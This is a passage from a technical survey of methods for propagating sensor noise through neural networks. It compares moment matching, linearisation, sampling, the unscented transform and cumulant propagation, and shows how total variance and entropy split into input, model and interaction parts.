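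$$p_1 \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{1+(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/3.29}} .$$

The constant 3.29 is $\pi^2/3$, the variance of the standard logistic distribution. For the robot's logits of 1.5 and 0.5, a standard deviation of 1.8 in each lowers the probability of the first class from 0.73 to 0.64. Noise moves the probability towards 0.5 but not past it.

The simpler approximation, which they used during training, divides each logit by its own factor $\sqrt{1+\sigma_k^2/3.29}$ and then applies the ordinary softmax. The approximation alone can shift the decision boundary and so change the predicted class. Suppose the first logit has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 3.1, and the second is exactly 1.0. Scaling reduces the first to 0.76, so the second class comes out ahead with a probability of 0.56. The exact average would keep the first class ahead, because the difference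 between the logits is symmetric around +0.5.

Computing the probability that noise reverses the order of two logits doesn't require a softmax. Kuang and Lin suggest applying a Heaviside step to the difference between the logits. By the first row of the table, the probability is $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt\nu)$, where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the mean and variance of the difference. Computing $\nu$ requires the covariance of the two logits.

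### How accurate moment matching is in deep networks

Kuang and Lin prove in their main theorem that, with smooth activation functions, the error of moment matching is proportional to the square of the input covariance rather than the covariance itself. This explains why moment matching is more accurate than linearisation when the noise is small.

The proof compares the average of a smooth function over the true outputs with its average over the matched Gaussian. A Taylor expansion of that function around the output mean has these terms:

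- The linear and quadratic terms agree, because the two distributions have the same mean and covariance.
- The cubic term depends on how lopsided the distribution is. A Gaussian is symmetric, and the network's curvature makes the true output lopsided only by an amount proportional to the covariance squared.
- The remaining terms are also of that order.

Linearisation already fails at the linear term, because of its uncorrected mean.

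Each further layer adds an error of the same order and multiplies the errors from earlier layers by a constant that depends on its weights. The order is therefore the same at any depth, but the constants multiply, so the bound could be very loose for a deep network. The proof also requires the activation function to have four bounded derivatives, which excludes the ReLU and the Heaviside step. A test on a deep sine network, with input variances from 0.1 down to 10⁻⁸, confirmed the predicted rate.

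The evidence for larger noise comes from the 36 kinds of random network on which linearisation's KL divergence was a median of about 340 times that of moment matching. These networks had three inputs, one output, and either five hidden layers of 400 units or 20 layers of 100. Kuang and Lin also tested two versions of the unscented transform, which runs the network on a few chosen inputs (seven, for three input dimensions) and combines the results with fixed weights. At an input standard deviation of 10, the KL divergence was a median of 33 times that of moment matching for the older version and 2,000 times for the newer one, which is now standard in tracking software.

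Ratios like these can exaggerate practical differences. A KL divergence of 0.001 corresponds to a mean that is wrong by less than a twentieth of a standard deviation, so reducing it a hundredfold would hardly matter to a user. The networks were also artificial, with weights that were either random or trained on ten random data points. Kuang and Lin acknowledge that they did not test large problems.

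Their other experiment used real data but concerned model uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks with fixed inputs. They trained networks with one hidden GeLU layer on eleven regression datasets and used a million random draws of the weights as the reference. The series of Wright and colleagues became more accurate as the number of terms rose from one to five. The exact formulas were even more accurate, with a KL divergence about ten times smaller, but they still differed from the reference because the product of a random weight and a random activation is not Gaussian.

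Kuang and Lin trained these networks by sampling and used the propagation formulas only afterwards. Many earlier studies used the same formula in training and testing, which can hide its errors. For example, if a formula always gives twice the correct variance, training can shrink the weights until the reported variance fits the data, and the predictions then look well calibrated. Good test scores for a network trained with a propagation method are therefore weak evidence that the method is correct.

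The computation needed for moment matching or linearisation with full covariances grows with the cube of the layer width, while that for an ordinary forward pass grows with the square. In the networks with 400-unit residual layers, moment matching took 88 milliseconds and 65,536 quasi-Monte Carlo samples (evenly spread random inputs) took 1.79 seconds. In the deeper, narrower networks, they took 24 and 878 milliseconds. If sampling time is proportional to the number of samples, one moment-matching pass takes as long as roughly 2,000 to 3,000 samples. Whether moment matching is worth that time depends on how precise the answer needs to be.

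### A network that defeats each method

Kuang and Lin constructed four small networks, each of which makes one method arbitrarily wrong. Two have already appeared: $\sin(x)$ with very noisy inputs, where linearisation fails, and the averaging network, where variance-only moment matching fails.

The unscented transform fails on the third network. With one standard Gaussian input, the transform evaluates the network at three points, $-\alpha$, 0 and $\alpha$. The function $\sin(\pi x/\alpha)$ is zero at all three, so the transform gives an output mean and variance of zero, although the true variance is about 0.5 for $\alpha = 1.7$.

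Full-covariance moment matching itself fails on the fourth. The first unit outputs 2 if a standard Gaussian input is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs a large number $\alpha$ if the first unit's output exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. The first unit never exceeds 2, so the final output is always 0. But moment matching replaces the values 0 and 2, each with probability one half, by a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, which exceeds 3 with probability 2.3%. It therefore gives the final output a mean of $0.023\alpha$ and a standard deviation of $0.15\alpha$, both of which grow without limit as $\alpha$ increases.

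A practical network is unlikely to contain exactly this arrangement, but it could come close near a decision boundary. If a hidden unit switches sharply, sensor noise can split its output into two separate groups, which a single Gaussian cannot represent.

### Methods that drop the single Gaussian

One solution is to use a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of Gaussians with different means and covariances. With enough Gaussians, a mixture can approximate almost any distribution. In the last example, two very narrow Gaussians at 0 and 2 would give the correct output.

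*Input uncertainty propagation through trained neural networks* (Monchot, Coquelin and colleagues, 2023) propagates a Gaussian mixture, splitting and merging its components. Splitting a wide Gaussian into narrower ones helps because the network is closer to linear over a short range. Merging similar components keeps their number manageable. Monchot and colleagues' main contribution is a rule that uses the Wasserstein distance to decide when to split. They prove that the estimated output distribution converges, and report high accuracy with a reasonable amount of computation compared with Monte Carlo sampling.

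Krapf, Hagn and colleagues (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Transformation*, do without Gaussians altogether. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region it is a linear function. If that function has an invertible matrix $W$ and, for simplicity, no constant term, the output density is

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(W^{-1}y)}{|\det W|} .$$

The determinant accounts for how much the function stretches the region. Summing over all regions gives the full output distribution. Where a region collapses onto a single point or a surface, the method keeps its probability concentrated there. For the robot's braking unit, $\max(0,\ 2.05 - \text{distance})$, a reading of 2.00 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m gives a 31% probability of exactly zero and a cut-off Gaussian above zero, which is the correct distribution.

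In practice, Krapf and colleagues cut each region into small pieces, send the centre of each piece through the network and collect the probabilities in a histogram. They prove that the error can be made as small as desired by using small enough pieces and histogram bins. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of uncertain inputs, which rules out fine grids for images. Cutting every edge into 100 parts gives 10,000 pieces for two uncertain inputs and ten billion for five.

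They tested the method on 13 public datasets, each with two levels of input uncertainty, and used a very large Monte Carlo simulation as the ground truth. They measured error by the L1 distance, the total area between two densities, which is 0 if the densities are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. On the Iris flower data with a quarter of the selected values uncertain, the error was 0.023 for their method and 1.854 for variance-only moment matching. Across all 26 tests, the error ranged from 0.012 to 0.304 for their method and from 0.52 to 1.86 for variance-only moment matching.

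The comparison is weaker evidence against moment matching than it appears. The input distributions were not Gaussian, and the L1 distance penalises a wrong shape even if the mean and variance are right. Krapf and colleagues also did not test moment matching with full covariances. Some figures for the unscented transform must be wrong, because they reach 22.9 on a scale with a maximum of 2.

*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) encloses a network between two ReLU networks to bound the probability that the network's output falls below any given value. The bounds hold at any resolution and converge to the true probability as the resolution increases. The method works for smooth activation functions, softmax and convolutional networks, which earlier methods of this kind did not cover.

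### Combining tangents with a few samples

*Uncertainty Propagation through Trained Deep Neural Networks Using Factor Graphs* (Daruna, Gong and colleagues, 2023) uses an approach from robot navigation. A factor graph represents unknown quantities as nodes and the relations between them as links called factors. A solver finds the most probable values of all the nodes together and calculates their covariances. Daruna and colleagues first gave every layer of ResNet-18 its own node, but this needed too much computation, so they kept only the input and output nodes.

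With one input node and an almost noise-free link, the output covariance of this reduced graph should match linearisation, $J\Sigma_x J^\top$. Daruna and colleagues instead used four input nodes, starting from randomly sampled inputs, and found little benefit from using more than four or five. Their method therefore combines derivatives with a small amount of sampling, which they think explains its accuracy.

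They used the 2-Wasserstein distance to compare the output covariances with those from Monte Carlo sampling. For two Gaussians in one dimension with the same mean, this is the difference between their standard deviations. The table gives the results for ResNet-18. In the first four rows, the network classifies CIFAR-10 photographs with pixel noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.2, and blurring makes the noise in neighbouring pixels correlated. In the last row, it estimates a robot's movement from its accelerometers and gyroscopes, with noise the researchers measured on the real sensor.

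| Test | Unscented transform | Linearisation | Factor graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise | 10.2 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Low noise, blurred | 10.0 | 0.037 | 0.0002 |
| High noise | 45.1 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| High noise, blurred | 10.6 | 0.50 | 0.029 |
| Robot movement | 0.384 | 0.033 | 0.004 |

The factor graph was closest in every row, although its advantage over linearisation was not statistically significant at low noise without blur. The advantage was largest with blurred images. The distance compares only covariances, so the table does not show whether any method had the correct mean. The software ran only on CPUs, not on the GPUs that normally run such networks.

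## Sampling noisy inputs, and what it costs

The methods described so far approximate either the network or the distributions inside it. **Input sampling** approximates neither, because it runs the unchanged network on many noisy copies of the reading:

1. Choose the number of copies, $N$.
2. Draw $N$ errors at random from the sensor's noise distribution and add each one to the reading, which gives the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$. If the errors of several inputs are correlated, draw them jointly.
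3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Calculate the mean and variance of the outputs:

$$\hat\mu = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f(x_i), \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^N \big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu\big)^2 .$$

The divisor is $N-1$ because the outputs lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean.

JCGM's 2008 supplement to the GUM sets out the same procedure for metrologists and adds a step, which is to sort the outputs by size. With a million outputs, the 25,000th from each end are the endpoints of a 95% interval, which can be lopsided if the output distribution is. The supplement also warns against calculating the variance as the mean square minus the squared mean. When the spread is small compared with the mean, that formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers and loses most of the correct digits.

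### How fast the error falls

If the $N$ outputs are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, their sum has variance $N\sigma^2$ and their average has variance $\sigma^2/N$. The typical error of the estimated mean is therefore $\sigma/\sqrt N$. Halving this error takes four times as many runs, and gaining one more correct digit takes a hundred times as many.

For Gaussian outputs, $(N-1)\hat\sigma^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which has mean $N-1$ and variance $2(N-1)$. The estimated variance therefore has a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/(N-1)}$, and the estimated standard deviation about half of that. Outputs with heavier tails need more runs. In general,

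$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\sigma^2)}{\sigma^4} = \frac{2}{N-1} + \frac{\kappa}{N},$$

where $\kappa$ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a Gaussian. For the robot's braking unit, $\max(0,\ 2.05-\text{distance})$, at a reading of 2.10 m, $\kappa$ is about 7.3, because the output is usually zero and occasionally much larger.

| Runs | Error of mean contact time | Relative error of variance, Gaussian output | Relative error of variance, braking unit |
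|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.045 s | 32% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.020 s | 14% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.006 s | 4.5% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 s | 0.14% | 0.3% |

A larger input makes each run slower but does not raise the number of runs needed for the mean and variance of one output, since the input dimension does not appear in these formulas. Kuang and Lin, however, write that sampling scales poorly with the input dimension.

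JCGM suggests a million runs to get the length of a 95% interval correct to one or two digits. If the model is too slow for that, it suggests doing 50 or 100 runs and assuming the output is Gaussian. An adaptive version adds batches of at least 10,000 runs until their results agree within a chosen tolerance.

### Why sampling is the reference

As $N$ grows, the estimates converge to the true mean and variance for practically any network, including those with softmax or attention, where exact moment matching has no formula. The noise can follow any distribution a computer can sample from, as long as the output has finite variance. No other method in this comparison has such a general guarantee, so researchers evaluate the others against sampling.

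The Monte Carlo reference has its own sampling error, which must be small compared with the error under test. For checking linearisation by sampling, JCGM recommends a tolerance one fifth of that needed in the result, which takes about 25 times as many runs. Ji and colleagues used 50,000 runs for each of 1,000 digit images.

Sampling is guaranteed to converge to the right answer only for the given network and the given noise. If the manufacturer has understated the sensor's error by half, the result will still reflect that mistake after a million runs. With few runs, the answer varies between repetitions, so the predicted class can change when the reading is near a decision boundary.

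### Input noise and model uncertainty together

Suppose the sensor contributes a variance of 0.04 s² to the predicted contact time, and uncertainty about the network's parameters contributes 0.05 s². With Monte Carlo dropout, drawing a new noisy input and a new dropout pattern for every run takes little computation. A hundred runs are enough to estimate the total variance, 0.09 s², to within about 14%. But an engineer cannot tell from the total whether to buy a better sensor or collect more training data.

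To separate the two parts, one can run each of $N$ noisy inputs through each of $M$ versions of the network and put the outputs in a table, with a row for each input and a column for each version. Outputs vary within a column only because of the input and within a row only because of the parameters. This takes $NM$ runs, which is 500 for 100 noisy inputs and a five-member ensemble, or 2,000 with 20 dropout patterns instead. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues consider sampling infeasible for large models because of the factor $N$, which linearisation avoids.

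The variance that comes from the input alone can be estimated by running each noisy input through two independently drawn versions of the network and taking the covariance between the paired outputs. This takes $2N$ runs, but the estimate is noisier than one from the full table.

### Choosing the inputs instead of drawing them

The **unscented transform** also runs the unchanged network on several inputs, but it calculates where to put them. With $d$ inputs it uses $2d+1$ sigma points: the reading itself and two more for each input. In the usual form, which *A software framework for stochastic model predictive control* and *DiffHybrid-UQ* (2024) both use, the points and their weights are

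$$\chi_0=\mu, \quad \chi_{\pm i} = \mu \pm \Big(\sqrt{(d+\lambda)\Sigma_x}\Big)_i, \qquad w_0 = \frac{\lambda}{d+\lambda}, \quad w_{\pm i} = \frac{1}{2(d+\lambda)} .$$

The subscript $i$ denotes a column of the matrix square root, and $\lambda$ controls how far the points lie from the reading. The result is the weighted mean and covariance of the outputs, though many versions adjust the central weight when computing the covariance.

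For $f(x)=x^2$, an input with mean 1 and variance 0.25, and $\lambda=2$, the points are 0.134, 1 and 1.866. Their squares are 0.018, 1 and 3.482, with weights 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The weighted mean of the squares is 1.25 and their weighted variance is 1.125, both exact. Linearisation gave 1 for both the mean and the variance.

*A software framework for stochastic model predictive control of nonlinear continuous-time systems* (2024) lists as advantages that the transform needs no derivatives and uses relatively few points. It needs five points for the robot's distance and speed, but 1,569 for a 28 × 28 image. That many random draws would already be enough to estimate the standard deviation of a Gaussian output to within 2%.

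In high dimensions, the sigma points also lie far from the reading. With $\lambda=0$ and independent pixel noise, each one changes a single pixel by $\sqrt{784}=28$ standard deviations, which real noise would never do. A negative $\lambda$ can bring the points closer, but they then capture little more than the slope and curvature at the reading, and the central weight becomes large and negative. Because each point changes only one pixel, the transform also misses effects that require two pixels to change together. For example, if the output is the product of two independent inputs with mean zero, it is zero at every sigma point.

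Some newer methods try to reduce these problems. *Few-sample Variational Inference of Bayesian Neural Networks with Arbitrary Nonlinearities* (2024) applies the transform to a network's nonlinear layers. This is a kind of moment matching that needs no special formula for each activation function. Minnozzi and Sagliano (2026), in *A Unified Unscented Transform for Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation*, use optimisation to choose points and weights that match the moments of a non-Gaussian distribution with as few points as possible. In most of their tests, their rule was more accurate than existing ones and used fewer points.

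The next table compares the costs for a classifier with 784 pixels and 10 logits.

| Method | Runs for one reading |
|---|---|
| Linearisation | 1 forward and 10 backward |
| Moment matching, variances only | about 2 forward |
| Moment matching, full covariances | 1, which took as long as 2,000 to 3,000 ordinary runs in Kuang and Lin's networks |
| Unscented transform | 1,569 forward |
| Sampling, standard deviation to within 7% | 100 forward |
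| Sampling, standard deviation to within 2% | about 1,000 forward |

When a rough error bar is enough, sampling takes less computation than many people assume. A sensor's specification is rarely accurate to 7%, so more than a hundred runs may add nothing useful. The runs are also independent, so a GPU can process them as one batch.

Ji and colleagues proposed a shortcut. They calculated the gradient at 667 noisy copies of an image, used the gradients to find the one direction in which noise mattered most, and fitted a quadratic curve along it. They drew 50,000 samples from the curve instead of the network, and the results agreed well with 50,000 runs of the network at about a hundredth of the computation. But if the output is close to Gaussian, as they found, then by the same arithmetic 667 plain runs would give the standard deviation to within 3%, which reduces the shortcut's advantage.

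### Rare failures

Suppose the robot fails only if its sensor is wrong by more than 0.475 m in one direction. With a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the probability of failure is about one in a million. A million random draws have a 37% chance of containing no failures. The relative error of an estimated probability $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, so reducing it to 10% here takes 100 million draws. If $N$ draws contain no failures, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about $3/N$.

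Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. It draws from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and multiplies each result by the ratio of the original probability density to the new one. If we centre the draws on an error of 0.475 m, half of them are failures, and a thousand draws give the one-in-a-million probability to within about 7%. Plain sampling would need nearly 200 million draws for the same accuracy. However, we have to know roughly where the failures are. If the new distribution misses some of them, the estimate will usually be too low.

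*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a test on small language models with one to four layers. The "failure" was the model ranking a particular token (a word or part of a word) highest, which had a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 100,000 runs. Two kinds of importance sampling, which used gradients to find inputs likely to cause the failure, were the most accurate. A method that split the model's internal activations into two parts and recombined them was less accurate, but still better than plain sampling.

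### Beating sampling in wide random networks

In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that calculation can beat sampling in one well-defined case. They study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the inputs are standard Gaussian. The task is to estimate the mean output of one particular network from its weights.

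Their method, cumulant propagation, extends moment matching beyond the mean and covariance. Cumulants are statistics of a distribution, defined through the averages of products. For three variables,

$$\mathbb{E}[XYZ] = \kappa(X,Y,Z) + \kappa(X,Y)\kappa(Z) + \kappa(X,Z)\kappa(Y) + \kappa(Y,Z)\kappa(X) + \kappa(X)\kappa(Y)\kappa(Z),$$

with one term for each way of dividing the variables into groups. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance or covariance. The third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth depends on the weight of the tails. Every cumulant beyond the second is zero for a Gaussian. When a standard Gaussian passes through a ReLU, the output has a third cumulant of 0.33, which moment matching discards.

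The algorithm carries all cumulants up to a chosen order $K$ through the network. It computes the effect of the weights on them exactly. It approximates the activation function with a Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials that, cut off at any degree, gives the best fit under a Gaussian with the unit's own mean and variance. It then combines the expansion's coefficients with the incoming cumulants to get the outgoing cumulants. With $K=2$, the algorithm is a form of moment matching with full covariances.

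The method works in wide networks because the inputs to their units are nearly Gaussian, so the higher cumulants are small. The covariance of two different units shrinks as the width grows, but the variance of a single unit does not, so cutting the series short causes much larger errors in the variance than in the covariance. Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle terms that repeat a unit. When they left out this step and a related correction, the error no longer fell with width.

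The main theorem on cumulant propagation covers networks of width $n$ with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. To reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$, sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of about $n^2$ operations each, or $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ in total. The basic version of cumulant propagation needs about the same number. A version that stores the cumulants in compressed form needs about $n/\varepsilon^2$, a factor of $n$ fewer, if the target error is no larger than order $1/n^2$. The constants hidden in these expressions depend on the depth, so the theorem doesn't show how wide a given network must be.

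The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers, with $K$ from 1 to 4. Wu and colleagues ran 17 billion samples to estimate the true means. At width 256 and equal computation, the compressed versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less in networks with four. In networks with eight, they did worse than sampling at $K = 4$. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

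For large widths, the squared error fell in proportion to $1/n^K$, as the theory predicts, and it grew roughly as the $K$th power of the number of layers. With $K=3$, doubling the width cuts the squared error to an eighth, and doubling the depth multiplies it by roughly eight. Sampling error does not grow with depth. In narrow networks, a higher $K$ sometimes made the estimates worse. Networks with GELU and tanh activations behaved much like those with ReLU.

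These comparisons count arithmetic operations. By running time, the method still outperformed sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but it generally did less well than by operation count because a small share of the operations ran in slow Python code. Better software could fix that.

Wu and colleagues also found that, in wide random networks, calculating the covariances between different units with the exact formulas from the previous section, instead of approximating them, makes very little difference to the estimated mean. The third and higher cumulants matter more.

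They matter most for rare events. In another test, the last activation function output 1 for inputs above 3 and 0 otherwise, so its mean was a small probability. With $K=3$, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was below 30% even for probabilities near two in a million, a hundred times smaller than sampling could detect with the same computation. It remained the best method down to about two in a hundred million, below which no method was much better than guessing zero. A hybrid that estimated the first three cumulants by sampling and calculated the tail from them was second best. Much of the gain therefore comes from describing the tail with a third cumulant, and the rest from calculating that cumulant accurately.

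None of this yet applies to a trained network with a noisy sensor. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training gives the weights structure, which can make particular high-order deviations from a Gaussian important. The algorithm discards these deviations. In a small test, a network of width 8 learned to imitate a random network of width 16 using a calculated error instead of a sampled one, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. The theorem also covers the mean output, whereas an error bar needs the variance, and it assumes inputs centered on zero instead of on a sensor reading.

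### Can calculation always match sampling?

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that for every type of network, there is an estimator at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time, up to a constant factor. This conjecture is called the matching sampling principle. The estimator takes the network's weights and an "explanation" of their structure, which can be up to about as long as the list of weights and doesn't need to be understandable to humans. To prevent the explanation from just containing the answer, the estimator must do well on average over many related questions about the same network.

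The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, this means the estimator may never assume that untried inputs behave like the ones it has tried, which is the assumption sampling relies on.

The argument for the conjecture is that sampling ignores the circuit's structure, and using that structure should never make an estimate worse. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, when a simple calculation predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must cause it. Perhaps only ten of the bits affect the output. An estimator that used this fact could get the exact answer by trying all 1,024 combinations of those bits.

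Structure could help even more with rare events. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is $10^{-18}$, and direct sampling would need about $10^{18}$ draws. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about 3 million draws by ARC's count, though a reliable estimate would take a few hundred million.

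The evidence in favour so far comes from problems with little structure to find. Besides random MLPs, ARC reports solutions for the volume where random half-spaces overlap, the chance that a random input satisfies a random logical formula, and the permanent (a relative of the determinant) of a random matrix of 1s and −1s. Very deep random networks, narrow ones at high precision, and random recurrent networks, which use the same weights repeatedly, remain unsolved. ARC reported substantial progress in 2025, but no complete solution, for a two-layer network with only the second layer trained.

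In the language-model test, by contrast, importance sampling outperformed the method that used the model's internals. But that method used only the last layer, so the result shows little about how well a better one could perform. Hilton acknowledges that ARC has not shown the principle to hold for realistic transformers.

Deliberately hidden structure is a harder problem. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. The conjecture could still be true, because it requires only that a suitable explanation exists, but nobody could find that explanation by inspecting the finished network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to record the structure while training creates it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and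 that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

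## Splitting the total variance into input, data and model parts

When a prediction's input and parameters are both uncertain, the law of total variance can split the total variance among the sources in two ways. The results differ because part of the variance exists only when both are uncertain.

### Two orders of conditioning

Let $x$ now stand for the unknown true input, spread around the reading according to the sensor's precision. For a given input and given parameters, the network predicts a mean $f(x,\theta)$ and an output-noise variance $\sigma_y^2(x,\theta)$. The parameters come from old training data and the sensor's error from a new measurement, so $x$ and $\theta$ are usually independent. The law of total variance first separates the output noise:

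$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_y^2(x,\theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(f(x,\theta)\big).$$

The first term is the data part. Applying the law again, to the second term, gives one of two results. Conditioning on the input gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[f]\big)}_{\text{input}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(f)\big]}_{\text{model}},$$

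and conditioning on the parameters gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}_x(f)\big]}_{\text{input}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}_x[f]\big)}_{\text{model}} .$$

Both equations are exact. We can see how they differ with $y = \theta x + \varepsilon$, where $\theta$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, $x$ has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the output noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1.

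- Averaged over $\theta$, the prediction is $2x$, which has variance $4 \times 1 = 4$.
- At a fixed $x$, the variance over $\theta$ is $0.25x^2$, and its average is $0.25 \times (9+1) = 2.5$.
- Averaged over $x$, the prediction is $3\theta$, which has variance $9 \times 0.25 = 2.25$.
- At a fixed $\theta$, the variance over $x$ is $\theta^2$, and its average is $4 + 0.25 = 4.25$.

| Split | Input | Model | Interaction | Data | Total |
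|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the input | 4 | 2.5 | – | 1 | 7.5 |
| Conditioning on the parameters | 4.25 | 2.25 | – | 1 | 7.5 |
| Interaction kept separate | 4 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 7.5 |

The two orders disagree about 0.25. Writing the product in terms of the two errors shows where it comes from:

$$\theta x = 6 + 2(x-3) + 3(\theta-2) + (\theta-2)(x-3).$$

The last three terms are uncorrelated and have variances 4, 2.25 and 0.25. The final one, the **interaction term**, is the product of the two errors. It is zero if either error is zero, so it can't be attributed to either source alone.

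*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, points out that the model variance of a linear model depends on the input. In the example, it is 1 at $x=2$ and 4 at $x=4$. If the input is uncertain, the model variance is too, and averaging it over the possible inputs gives 2.5 instead of the 2.25 at $x=3$.

The order of conditioning corresponds to the order in which an engineer removes the sources of uncertainty. A perfect sensor would reduce the variance by 4 on average, and enough training data to determine $\theta$ would then reduce it by another 2.5. In the reverse order, the data would reduce it by 2.25 and the sensor by another 4.25. An engineer deciding which to buy next would therefore compare 4 for the sensor with 2.25 for the data.

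### Sharing out the interaction

Any function of independent inputs can be broken up this way. In sensitivity analysis, which studies how a model's inputs affect its output, the resulting shares of the total variance are called Sobol indices. In the example, the input's first-order index is $4/7.5$, or 53%, and its total index, which includes the interaction, is 57%.

Shapley effects, borrowed from game theory, divide each interaction equally among the sources involved (*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, 2021). The input would get 4.125 and the model 2.375. For independent sources, a Shapley effect always lies between the first-order and total indices (*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, 2017). Equal division avoids choosing an order, but a perfect sensor would not reduce the variance by 4.125 in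 either order.

Sobol indices lose their usual meaning if the sources of uncertainty are dependent. For example, if the same sensor, with an unknown constant offset, recorded both the training data and the new reading, the offset would affect both the learned parameters and the error of the new reading. Shapley effects still add up to the total variance when the sources are dependent.

The number of possible orders grows with the number of sources. *The circadian oscillator analysed at the single‐transcript level*, a study of gene activity, divides the variance in a cell's number of RNA molecules by conditioning on several of the cell's properties in turn. Three such properties can be ordered in six ways.

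### Where each method puts the 0.25

An ensemble member is one draw of $\theta$. If we propagate the input noise through each member and average the resulting variances, the input part is 4.25, which includes the interaction, and the variance between the members' means is 2.25. Loquercio and colleagues' combination of moment matching with dropout also averages variances this way. If we instead use the tangent of the averaged network, the input part is 4. Adding the ensemble's variance at the reading, 2.25, gives a total that omits the interaction. Any method that reports only three parts, including the unified method of Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, has to include the interaction in one of them or leave it out.

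Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, studied Bayesian neural networks with an extra random input that represents unobserved influences on the outcome. They conditioned only on the weights and called the remaining variance aleatoric. In the example, this gives a model part of 2.25 and an aleatoric part of 5.25, which contains the input part, the interaction and the output noise.

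Input sampling can estimate the interaction separately, using a table of predictions with noisy inputs as rows and network versions as columns. The variance between row averages estimates the input part, the variance between column averages estimates the model part, and the remaining variance estimates the interaction. With few network versions, the variance between row averages also includes a little of the interaction, but this is easy to correct.

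In the example, the choice of order matters less than the size of the ensemble. A variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71% if their predictions are Gaussian. For a model part of 2.25, the error is 1.6, more than six times the interaction. The interaction becomes important when the errors in the slope and the input are both large compared with their respective averages. If $\theta$ and $x$ both had mean zero, the interaction would be the only variance besides the output noise.

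### The same split for class probabilities

For classifiers, researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy. For class probabilities $p_k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k ,$$

measured in bits. It is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for two equally likely classes. The mutual information $I(y;x)$ is the average amount by which the entropy of $y$ falls when we learn $x$. It plays the role of the variance of an average, and the total entropy splits into

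$$H(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(y \mid x,\theta)\big] + I(y;\,x,\theta).$$

The first term is the data part. The second can be divided in two orders, just like the variance:

$$I(y;\,x,\theta) = I(y;x) + I(y;\theta \mid x) = I(y;\theta) + I(y;x \mid \theta).$$

Suppose the robot's true distance is equally likely to be 1.95 m or 2.05 m. Two networks fit the training data equally well, but one switches from "brake" to "carry on" at 2.00 m and the other at 2.10 m. At 1.95 m both give "brake" a probability of 0.9. At 2.05 m the first network gives it 0.1 and the second 0.9. The average probability of "brake" across these four predictions is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so uncertainty about the input and the parameters accounts for the other 0.412 bits.

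| Split, in bits | Input | Model | Interaction | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the input | 0.147 | 0.266 | – | 0.469 |
| Conditioning on the parameters | 0.266 | 0.147 | – | 0.469 |
| Interaction kept separate | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.119 | 0.469 |

The interaction is almost as large as the input or model part, and the order of conditioning determines which source appears more important. An interaction this large is likely near a decision boundary, because the networks disagree about some of the possible inputs and agree about others. The interaction can be negative only when the input and parameters are dependent.

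Entropy can also be used for numerical outputs. *Information-theoretic sensitivity analysis* recommends it over variance because it does not assume normally distributed outputs. Depeweg and colleagues give both a variance and an entropy decomposition. In the entropy version, the epistemic term is $I(y;\theta)$, which is the most common formula for model uncertainty in classifiers. This version leaves the interaction in the aleatoric part.

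### When the model's own beliefs are wrong

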